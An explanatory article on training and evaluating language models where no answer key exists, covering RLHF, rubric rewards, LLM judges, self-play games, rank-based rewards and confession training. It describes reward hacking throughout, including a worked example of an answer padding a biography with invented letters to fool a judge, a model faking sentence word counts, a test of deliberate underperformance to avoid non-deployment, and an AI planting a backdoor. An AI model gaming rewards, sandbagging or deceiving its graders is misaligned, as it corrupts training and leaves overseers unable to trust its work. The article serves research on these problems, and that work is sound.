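# Training and evaluating AI on tasks without precise ground truth, and whether methods carry over between them

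## What makes a task hard to verify?

*Ground truth* is a known correct answer or label against which someone can check an output. Research on training AI without precise ground truth deals with tasks where nobody can easily check outputs this way. Much of the recent progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has come from training in mathematics and programming, where ground truth is plentiful. But much of what people want from these models falls outside those fields, including true statements about obscure subjects, honest advice and sound judgement about research. Researchers looking for ways to train on such tasks often begin with factual errors, because a person with enough time can still check a fact, and hope that the same methods will work where no such check exists.

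A user might ask the same model to solve 3x + 7 = 22 and to write a short biography of the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin.

If a model solves 3x + 7 = 22 and answers x = 5, a reader can check the answer in one line by substitution, without knowing how the model found it. A biography of Hodgkin might contain forty claims, and some are much harder to check than others. Her birth in Cairo in 1910 and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1964 take a minute to confirm in a reference work, but a remark she supposedly made to a student may take a trip to an archive. Archival records can't settle whether she was the most important crystallographer of her century, and a reader may also object to what the biography leaves out. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of when models give in to pressure from users, therefore treats the difficulty of checking as a property of each claim rather than of the task.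 A reader can catch a wrong common fact by looking it up and a wrong solution to an equation by substitution, but has no way to check an answer to an open question.

### From a check to a training signal

Developers use such checks to train models as well as to grade them. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, receives a number called the *reward* for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned higher rewards. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, because they treat it as a rule for producing outputs.

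In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the reward comes from a *verifier*, a procedure that automatically checks whether an output is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, introduced the method under that name. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the model writes five attempts at each problem. A script extracts the final answer from each attempt, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1, and a wrong or unreadable answer earns 0. The training algorithm compares the five attempts and makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones. If all five score the same, the rewards provide no training signal for that problem.

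In the notation of *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),\qquad r(x,y)\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here x is the request, y the output, and π_θ the policy with adjustable weights θ. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of a reference model π_ref, normally the model at the start of this training stage. The constant β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

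The biography has no reference text to match. For requests of this sort developers have mostly used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns from their choices to predict how people would score an output. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

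where r_φ is the learned score. RLHF is the older method, and *Tulu 3* presents RLVR as the same objective with a verification function in the reward model's place. Everything turns on where the number comes from. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, explain the weakness of the learned score: many different scoring rules fit a limited set of human comparisons equally well, and the reward model may have learned a wrong one. A policy that finds the places where the rule is wrong can raise its reward without doing the task better, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The drift penalty limits this by keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the score was roughly right.

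Developers can also replace the human readers with an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. A judge with web access can check the claims about Hodgkin one by one, but each grade takes several searches, whereas grading the equation takes one comparison.

### Wei's five properties

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this contrast in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties, and the two requests differ greatly on them.

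| Property | Equation | Biography |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | For dates and places, but not for emphasis or tone |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Yes, far less than one | No, each text needs dozens of searches |
| Scale: many checks run at the same time | Yes | Only with a larger budget for judges and searches |
| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Almost | No: sources conflict, judges slip, and accuracy is only part of quality |
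| Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions from better to worse | No, an answer is right or wrong | Partly: the share of true claims ranks texts by accuracy alone |

The "almost" for the equation is needed because checking can still go wrong. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out that even with an expert's reference answer, a script may extract the wrong piece of text or miss a match. Wei is not very concerned about the missing continuous reward, since averaging many right-or-wrong marks gives a graded score. Some problems have all five properties, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Every valid attempt has a size, and a program can rank thousands of them. Wei gives this as an example of what AlphaEvolve, a guess-and-check system from Google, can optimise.

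Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. This fits the law's claim about tasks that are easy to check, but barely tests its claim about tasks that are hard to check, because, as Wei says, a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 proposal for grading AI agents on software engineers' daily work, similarly says that common benchmarks include too few tasks that are hard to evaluate, and so may overstate what models can do on long projects. Wei also calls the relation "proportional", which is more precise than a list of five properties can justify.

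Objective truth may matter less than its place at the top of the list suggests. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists both the funniness of a joke and a sudoku as easy to verify. People disagree about jokes, but the ground truth is human judgement, so we can check a joke by asking a few people. A medical paper's finding is hard to verify, even though everyone accepts that there is a fact of the matter, because the ground truth is out in the world.

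Preparation can also make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases saves the reviewer from reading the code closely. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) classifies tasks by the role of such added information. In a fully verifiable task, the request alone determines the answer, as with the equation. In an "ideally verifiable" task, the request and some further context together determine it, and a checker who has that context can work quickly. In an unverifiable task, disagreement remains whatever context is supplied. A dossier on Hodgkin with sources for every date, post and prize would let a checker verify much of the biography by quick comparison instead of slow research, but it would not help verify the sentence about the most important crystallographer of the century.

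### Open-ended, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Two definitions from 2026 describe tasks that are harder to verify than an equation, and they differ. Prasad and colleagues call a behaviour *open-ended* if nobody can cheaply and automatically verify, without an LLM judge, that an output has the desired property, and if many different answers should satisfy the request. They write that precise verification of such behaviours is "either overly expensive or altogether infeasible". Their own case, false claims in long answers, is expensive but feasible to verify, because they could obtain labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that could search the web. If checking had been infeasible, they would have had no trustworthy labels.

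*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses plans to let AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. It distinguishes two things "open-ended" can mean, that a task lacks clear criteria or that people judge it poorly. Tasks range from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the result. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. They can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, though hardly anyone could write down what makes an image a picture of a bus. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* when human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

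The word "systematically" matters in that definition because a developer can reduce random errors by averaging the verdicts of more judges, but not errors that all the judges make in the same direction. Adding judges then only makes the error look like consensus, and a policy trained on their verdicts will learn to reproduce it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

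Different parts of the biography fall in different places on this map. Its dates are crisp, though tedious to check. Its prose is fuzzy but easy to supervise, since most readers can tell a clear paragraph from a muddled one. Its judgment of Hodgkin's place in the history of science is also fuzzy, and may be hard to supervise if historians of the period share a bias.

A task can be hard to verify for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Some checks are *laborious*. Wei notes that verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Others are *slow*. In another of Wei's examples, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but a trial of its benefits for the general population would take years, however much money was spent on it. Some questions are *contested*, such as which side of a policy dispute is right, and more evidence may not resolve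 the disagreement. A task can also be *beyond the judge's ability*. Bowkis and colleagues expect that AI systems may one day support a safety claim with arguments built on concepts that no human can follow. Finally, a check can be *unsafe to try*, such as putting a powerful AI system in a position to cause serious harm to see whether it would.

Tasks that are hard to verify only because checking is expensive will probably be solved first. They have right answers, so someone can pay for a few thousand of them and train a cheaper grader to imitate the expensive one. Contested questions have no right answer to pay for. Tasks beyond the judge's ability are worse, because the judge will produce labels that look like ground truth but are wrong in a consistent direction. A successful experiment on expensive tasks would not solve either of these other problems.

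### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of the hope for training AI on hard tasks rests on the belief that judging work takes less effort or skill than producing it. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argues for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level, and that buyers can compare phones they could not build. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, but reviewing committees still agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 62% of them. The reviews therefore do provide a signal, for roughly a hundredth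 of the effort, but it is weaker than the 77% figure suggests, and some of the agreement may come from committees making the same mistakes.

Leike also argues from computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some problems are easier to check than to solve. But NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so this belief applies only to tasks at the easy-to-check end of Wei's scale.

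Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a computer program that halts, such as a single line that prints a greeting, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a general account of when this happens. If a question has exactly one right answer, checking cannot be much harder than answering, because a checker can work out the answer and compare. If it has many right answers, the producer can pick an easy one, but the checker must be able to judge any answer, including borderline cases. Having many right answers does not always make checking hard. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but the last digit is enough to identify one. The biography is harder to check. Its author can keep to well-documented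 episodes, but a fact-checker has to deal with every claim the author chose to make.

Defenders of the principle can reasonably reply that, in ordinary delegation, a client does not need to decide every case and can send back anything unclear with a request for something simpler. For example, if it is not obvious whether a program halts, the client can ask for one that obviously does. Hidden flaws are also often easy to confirm once somebody points them out.

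The answer is weaker when the work seems clear but is wrong. This can happen even when nobody intends to deceive. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap. The problem is worse when the producer is trying to deceive, as Leike acknowledges. In one of his examples, a malicious AI system plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible sees nothing wrong in the code. Leike also doubts that reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer considers the code too dangerous to run.

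The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the principle even for everyday life. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces a broad disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this point. Wentworth thinks most goods in an ordinary house have flaws that the buyer never notices but would have paid to avoid, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. Wentworth also cannot say how anyone would verify that a refrigerator is the best one for its owner's long-term values, even with a purported proof, because the proof would rest on assumptions about values that the owner does not fully understand. A commenter objects that shoppers only need a refrigerator that is worth its price after a modest amount of research, not the best one. The objection is fair for shopping, and most delegation between people works on the same terms.

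Training, however, puts far more strain on a check than shopping does. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that any verifier can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates, testing each one, and keeping those that pass. With an exact verifier, whatever passes is correct. With an approximate judge, selection raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular output is correct. Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten kinds of error, which is useful for a single honest author. A policy trained against the same reviewer for thousands of rounds loses reward for those nine kinds but never for the tenth, so its remaining errors are increasingly of the tenth kind. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier essay by Leike, raised this as the main objection to the whole approach, since rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also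 rewards research that fools the reviewer. The size of the effect depends on how strongly training optimizes for the reviewer's approval and on which errors the reviewer misses, and we can't infer either from a general principle about checking and doing.

Measurements on language models suggest, with some qualifications, that verifying a solution is easier than producing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then marked each step of their own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model marked a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving, as judged by human annotators. This comparison is easy to pass when a model solves badly, because if only 30% of its steps are right, it can mark 70% correctly by rejecting every step.

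*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) weights right and wrong candidates equally, so a model that accepts or rejects everything scores no better than chance. The paper also distinguishes three reasons why a model might be better at checking answers than producing them. For computational problems, searching for a solution takes a lot of computation. In matters of taste, people and models can recognise quality that they cannot produce. With facts, recognising the right answer is easier than recalling it from memory, just as a person may pick a name from a list without being able to supply it.

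To study the factual case, researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. During part of the training, checking was well above chance while recall was near zero. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed and checking declined more slowly. Next, they changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models now stated the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The training text never stated that the old answer was now false, and real news rarely does so either. If a developer used such a model as a judge, it would reward a biography for outdated facts, even though it would give the current ones when asked directly.

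## How can a model be trained without an answer key?

When no verifier can supply the reward, developers compute it from a substitute for the correct answer, such as people's preferences, a list of criteria, the outcome of a game, a measured score, or the model's own report of what it did. Each substitute matches real quality for only some outputs, and training tends to push the model towards outputs where the substitute becomes less reliable.

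### Learned preference scores

In RLHF, developers usually fit the reward model to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference in score between two answers into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

Here y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights φ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

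The comparisons constrain the score only for the kinds of answers that raters compared. Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of short biographies and always prefer the more accurate one, which in this sample is also the longer one. A score that counts true claims and a score that counts words would both predict all 1,000 choices. A developer can distinguish the two scores by collecting pairs in which the shorter biography is more accurate. But answers also differ in tone, layout, confidence and many other ways, and no affordable set of comparisons will separate accuracy from every combination of them.

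The ambiguity does little harm while the policy writes the sort of text that raters saw. It starts to matter when training pushes the score up. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the subject, define a *proxy gap*

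$$\Delta(x,y)=r^{\star}(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y),$$

where r* is the quality that the developer wants and r̃ is the reward that training uses. In these terms, reward hacking means raising r̃ while r* falls. Early in training the two usually rise together. A biography that grows from 200 words to 600 probably gains true claims as well as length. If it keeps growing, the policy ends up writing texts unlike any that the raters compared. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and a score that really counts words goes on rewarding padding.

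Wang, Tian and colleagues classify hacks by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length or flattery, reasoning steps that the grader ignores, the judge's biases, or the test files and tools around the task. Exact verifiers are vulnerable too. One that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a valid derivation as to a lucky guess with an invented derivation.

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that training on scores from a learned reward model can improve a model on some tasks and make it worse on others. They trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with ordinary RLHF, using prompts from existing preference datasets. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 32.66 to 33.85, but it improved on only three and got worse on four. Its score on IFEval, which tests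 whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 72.6 to 67.3. Training with the same reward model on more varied prompts raised the average to 37.47, and only one benchmark score fell.

### Rubrics as rewards

A *rubric* replaces the single learned score with a written list of criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational measurement. They distinguish *analytic* rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality separately, from *atomic* ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. A developer can read a rubric and correct a bad criterion, but can hardly do the same with a reward model's weights.

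Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used yes-or-no criteria to train a model on medical and scientific questions. A stronger model read each question together with a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for that question alone. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, for example as avoiding misinformation, so that an answer gains by meeting them. An LLM judge then decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

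$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric for the biography of Dorothy Hodgkin has three criteria, and the policy writes three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the 1964 Nobel Prize and the work it honoured | 1.0 | Met | Met | Met |
| Explains how X-rays reveal the structure of a molecule | 0.7 | Not met | Met | Met |
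| Avoids false statements about her life | 0.9 | Met | Not met | Judge marks it as met |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.6 = 0.73 | 1.7 / 2.6 = 0.65 | 2.6 / 2.6 = 1.00 |

Answer A is accurate but never explains the method. Answer B explains it well but puts Hodgkin's birth in Oxford instead of Cairo. Answer C games the rubric by mentioning the prize in its opening sentence, adding a stock paragraph on crystallography, and filling the rest with invented letters and conversations. The judge has no evidence against the letters, so it marks the last criterion as met. With correct marking, C would score 0.65, the same as B.

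A perfect judge would catch C, but the rubric would still be incomplete. A bare three-sentence reply could meet all three criteria and score 1.00, because no criterion covers completeness or style. A policy can therefore exploit both the judge's mistakes and the rubric's omissions.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed sum, though it is harder to see where a mark came from. Using one generic list of criteria for all questions worked less well than writing criteria for each question.

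In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested on another 1,000. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| What the judge used to mark answers during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
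| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Writing down criteria raised the score by about 8 points, even without a reference answer. Basing the rubrics on reference answers, which are close to an answer key, added another 4 points. Rubrics written without a reference scored slightly higher than reference answers (32.0% versus 31.7%), but the difference is too small to show that they work better.

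HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which favours a model trained with rubrics. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and scored the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where neither concern applies, the best rubric method beat plain 1-to-10 marking by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

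A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as training continues. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that when a model was trained on fiction writing with a static rubric, its training reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not become consistently better than the original model's. The paper proposes starting with one criterion and adding another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. A frozen copy of the original model compares each story with every other story written for the same prompt, and a story's reward on each criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. This can work without a stronger judge because the original model could already pick out stories better than its average one.

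The policy, Qwen3-4B, beat its original version in 73.9% of comparisons on a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, compared with 57.5% for a model trained with a static rubric. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On a second writing benchmark, however, the two methods scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 before training. The method changes both the schedule of criteria and the way of scoring, so we can't tell from the 73.9% figure alone how much the curriculum contributed. The schedule can also only introduce criteria that somebody thought of in advance, so it wouldn't have added one about invented letters if nobody had included it.

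Another remedy is to make an output pass harder checks before the rubric counts at all. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, did this for small web applications. An application with an invalid format or broken source code earns 0, and one that would fail when run earns 0.1. Only an application that passes these gates reaches the rubric, where it earns

$$R=0.2+0.8\,(1-P),$$

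where P adds up penalties for unmet requirements according to their severity, with a cap just below 1. A well-described program that doesn't run therefore always earns less than a plain one that does. The training raised the pass rate of a large open model, Ling-3.0-Flash, on the benchmark MiniAppBench to 41.25%, 14.4 points above its level after supervised training. The method also puts more weight on the pieces of code that seem responsible for a failure, so the gates do not account for the whole gain. They also depend on diagnosing the source code, and essays and advice offer few equivalents.

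### Rewriting the task so that a check exists

Some researchers change the task so that its answers can be checked exactly. Zhang and colleagues took about 20,000 requests from existing preference datasets, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. Their method, *verifiable multiple-choice reformulation* (VMR-RLVR), shows the model a request with both answers in random order. The model reasons about them and names the better one, A or B. A script compares the letter with the recorded preference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

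The check is exact, but it only measures agreement with an earlier preference. If a rater preferred the longer of two biographies because of its length, that biography becomes the correct answer. The method changes how a model learns from preference data but doesn't improve the data.

Rewriting the task as multiple choice also changes what the model practises. The model chooses the better of two existing biographies, but a user wants it to write a good one. When the researchers trained on multiple-choice questions alone, the model's responses became very short, as one might expect when the reward depends on a single letter. To prevent this, they added an ordinary RLHF reward with a weight of 0.1 on a small set of open-ended prompts, so the final method still relies on a reward model to train the original skill.

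With that addition, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 40.76 over the seven open-ended benchmarks, compared with 37.47 for RLHF with the same number of samples and computing budget. *Direct preference optimization* trains a model to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, without a separate reward model. With the same preference pairs, it averaged only 33.77, so access to the pairs does not explain the gain. However, the average combines benchmarks with very different scales, and nearly half of the 3.29-point improvement over RLHF comes from one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0.

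Practice at judging answers seemed to help this model write them. The benefit nearly disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model without built-in reasoning, where the method beat RLHF by only 0.50 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that already reasons well. This may be because a reasoning model compares possible answers before it writes, and so can use what it learned from judging them, but the experiment does not test this directly.

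*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents *reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards* (RLSVR), which keeps the original task and builds a game around it. The training program sets a hidden variable that affects the conditions under which the model does the task. The model must then work out the variable from the resulting outputs. The program can check the answer exactly because it set the variable.

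SpyRL is based on the party game *Who Is the Spy?* In the summarization version, five players, all run by the same model, each summarize a government report. Four see the whole report, while the fifth, the spy, sees it with a continuous 20% of the text masked. Each player then reads all five summaries and votes for the one that seems to come from the masked text. A correct vote earns 1 and a wrong vote earns 0.

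The votes also determine the rewards for writing. If the spy receives m_u votes and the n_c other players receive m̄_c votes on average, then the spy u and another player j receive

$$r_u=-\beta(m_u-\bar m_c),\qquad r_j=\frac{\beta}{n_c}(m_u-\bar m_c)-\lambda(m_j-\bar m_c),$$

where β and λ set the strength of the two effects. Suppose both equal 1, the spy gets three votes, and one other player gets two. The average for the four other players is 0.5 votes. The spy then receives −2.5, the other suspect −0.875, and each of the remaining three players 1.125, for a total of zero. The program also subtracts the usual reward for each role, so that a spy doesn't lose merely for having had the worse text.

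Only the reward for voting is strictly verifiable. The paper's pseudocode labels the writers' rewards "non-verifiable" because they depend on what other players think of a text. In the story-writing version, the voting instructions list shallow content, weak narrative craft and low creativity as grounds for suspicion, so the writer in effect faces an LLM judge with a rubric. Unlike an ordinary judge, this one also trains on a question with a known answer, which places some constraint on its judgments.

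Playing the game well with summaries takes much of the skill of summarizing. A summary that omits a main finding looks as if its writer never saw that finding, so writers gain by covering the report well. In 100 games for each of two tasks, players with more votes against them tended to write texts that GPT-4o ranked lower. But the reward also favours texts that don't stand out, so a correct summary with an unusual emphasis might attract votes. The approach also works only if hiding part of the input makes the output worse. A summary has a single source text, but a judgement about whether a line of research is promising may draw on hundreds of papers, and masking one of them might leave the judgement just as good.

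SpyRL did well on tasks that suit it, such as summarization and story writing. After SpyRL training, Qwen3-4B beat its untrained version in 73.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, averaged over five summarization benchmarks. Absolute Zero, an earlier method in which a model sets and solves its own problems, reached 61.5%. In a blind comparison on one set of prompts, ten doctoral students preferred SpyRL's stories to the untrained model's 80% of the time. A model trained with GPT-4o and a rubric wrote stories that were about as good, but the judging cost about $900. SpyRL won 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons against that model on two benchmarks.

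The game stops working well if the voters don't improve along with the writer. When the researchers froze the voting skill and trained only the writing, accuracy in the mathematical version levelled off at 72.3% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 79.5% for the full method. Training both skills at once lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 53.1%. The early votes were close to random, so the writer learned from bad rewards and then gave the voters worse texts to learn from. The full method avoids this by training the two skills in turn.

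### Ranking solutions by a measured score

In some tasks nobody knows the best answer, but a program can still measure how good an answer is. A delivery company may not know the shortest route through 500 towns, but it can check that a proposed route visits every town and add up the distances. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used problems of this type from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. The model being trained wrote 16 programs for each problem. The researchers ran each program on the same 10 hidden test cases, rejected invalid results, and recorded a score for each valid one.

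Using the raw scores as rewards causes two problems. Suppose program A finds a route 10 km shorter than program B's on each of nine small maps, while B's route is 5,000 km shorter on one large map. B's routes are 491 km shorter on average, although A did better on nine of the ten maps. Lin and colleagues call this *scale dominance*. The other problem, *frequency dominance*, is that a common mediocre method can get more total reinforcement than a rare good one. If one program with a clever method has an advantage of 1.0 in the training update, and ten versions of a mediocre method have 0.2 each, the mediocre method gets twice as much reinforcement in total.

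Their method, RiVER, ranks the programs separately on each test case, which removes differences of scale. For a group of G programs, a program with rank r on a test case then earns

$$s=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if its result is invalid,}\\ 1 & \text{if it ranks first,}\\ \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{G-1-r}{G-3},\,0,\,1\right)-0.5 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. With 16 programs, the winner gets 1, the runner-up 0.5 and the last valid program −0.5. Tied programs share the average of their ranks, so two joint winners have rank 1.5 and get 0.5 each. The reward for the whole program is its average over the test cases.

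Lin and colleagues trained on only 12 contest problems. On ALE-Bench, which uses other problems from the same contest series, RiVER raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 845 to 987, compared with 903 for training on raw scores and 960 for training on ranks with evenly spaced rewards. RiVER also raised the model's scores on ordinary programming tests that have right answers, by an average of 2.4 points. Raw-score training brought Qwen3-8B no such benefit, but a second model, GLM-Z1-9B, gained 4.1 points from it on one of those tests, compared with 5.5 from RiVER. The GLM-Z1-9B result contradicts Lin and colleagues' claim that raw-score training doesn't help on these tests.

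RiVER doesn't need a reference solution, but it does need an exact measurement of quality. Route length has most of Wei's five properties, unlike the truth or usefulness of a biography. A developer could likewise rank biographies by a judge's scores, which would remove differences of scale between requests, but a judge that mistakes invented letters for real ones would still rank the biographies that use them first. Ranks are also relative, so the best of 16 programs gets the full reward of 1 even if all 16 are poor.

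### Rewarding an honest report

The methods described so far try to score the work itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) instead describes training a model to report where its work falls short. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a second output, the *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward the answer received and is also rewarded for the confession.

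The confession judge receives no label showing whether the model followed its instructions. If developers had such labels, they could penalize violations directly. OpenAI argues that a truthful account with evidence is generally easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up from OpenAI (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses an example to show that a confession judge can be quite easy to fool, provided that honest admissions are even easier to confirm. In the example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake one, so cheating has five times the expected reward. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, an honest admission has a higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts it more than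 50% of the time. This is likely if the model can point to the line of code that cheats.

OpenAI tested this by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number, such as "(12)", after sentences of a different length. As training went on, the judge became worse at catching violations in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

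In broader tests, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and evaluated it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it concealed is higher, because the 4.4% is measured against all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If it broke instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it failed to admit 22% of its violations. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later training run. Training made the model much more likely to clearly admit bad behaviour, but made little difference to its confessions when it had behaved well.

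The argument for confessions depends on the model knowing what it did. According to OpenAI, most missed violations came from confusion, either because instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed a mistake. A model may be able to admit that it invented a letter to fill out Hodgkin's biography, but if it learned a wrong date from its training data, it will honestly report that the date is correct, and a judge without labels may well agree. Confession training therefore suits deliberate shortcuts better than factual errors that the model believes.

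Motives are harder to uncover than actions. In one test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, to see whether it would give wrong answers on purpose. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the threshold. A confession can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, because it follows a fixed list of goals and instructions.

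Because the method needs no labels, developers could add it to every task they use for reinforcement learning, not only to special honesty tests. OpenAI presents it as a way to find bad behaviour, so developers still have to decide how to respond to what they find. If they lowered the reward for the main answer whenever the model confessed, they would discourage confessions.

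## How can performance be measured without an answer key?

A model's reward can rise during training without the model getting better at its task, since it may have learned to exploit the reward. Checking whether it has improved requires a separate evaluation. Evaluations often use the same tools as training, such as rubrics and LLM judges, but models are optimized much less against evaluation scores than against the training reward.

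Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's biographies cites a letter that the model invented, and the judge is fooled. An evaluation of 1,000 biographies will include about one such case, which will hardly affect the average score. In training, the model writes tens of thousands of biographies, the judge rewards every invented letter, and each reward makes the model more likely to invent another. A judge may therefore be accurate enough to compare two finished models but not accurate enough to train them.

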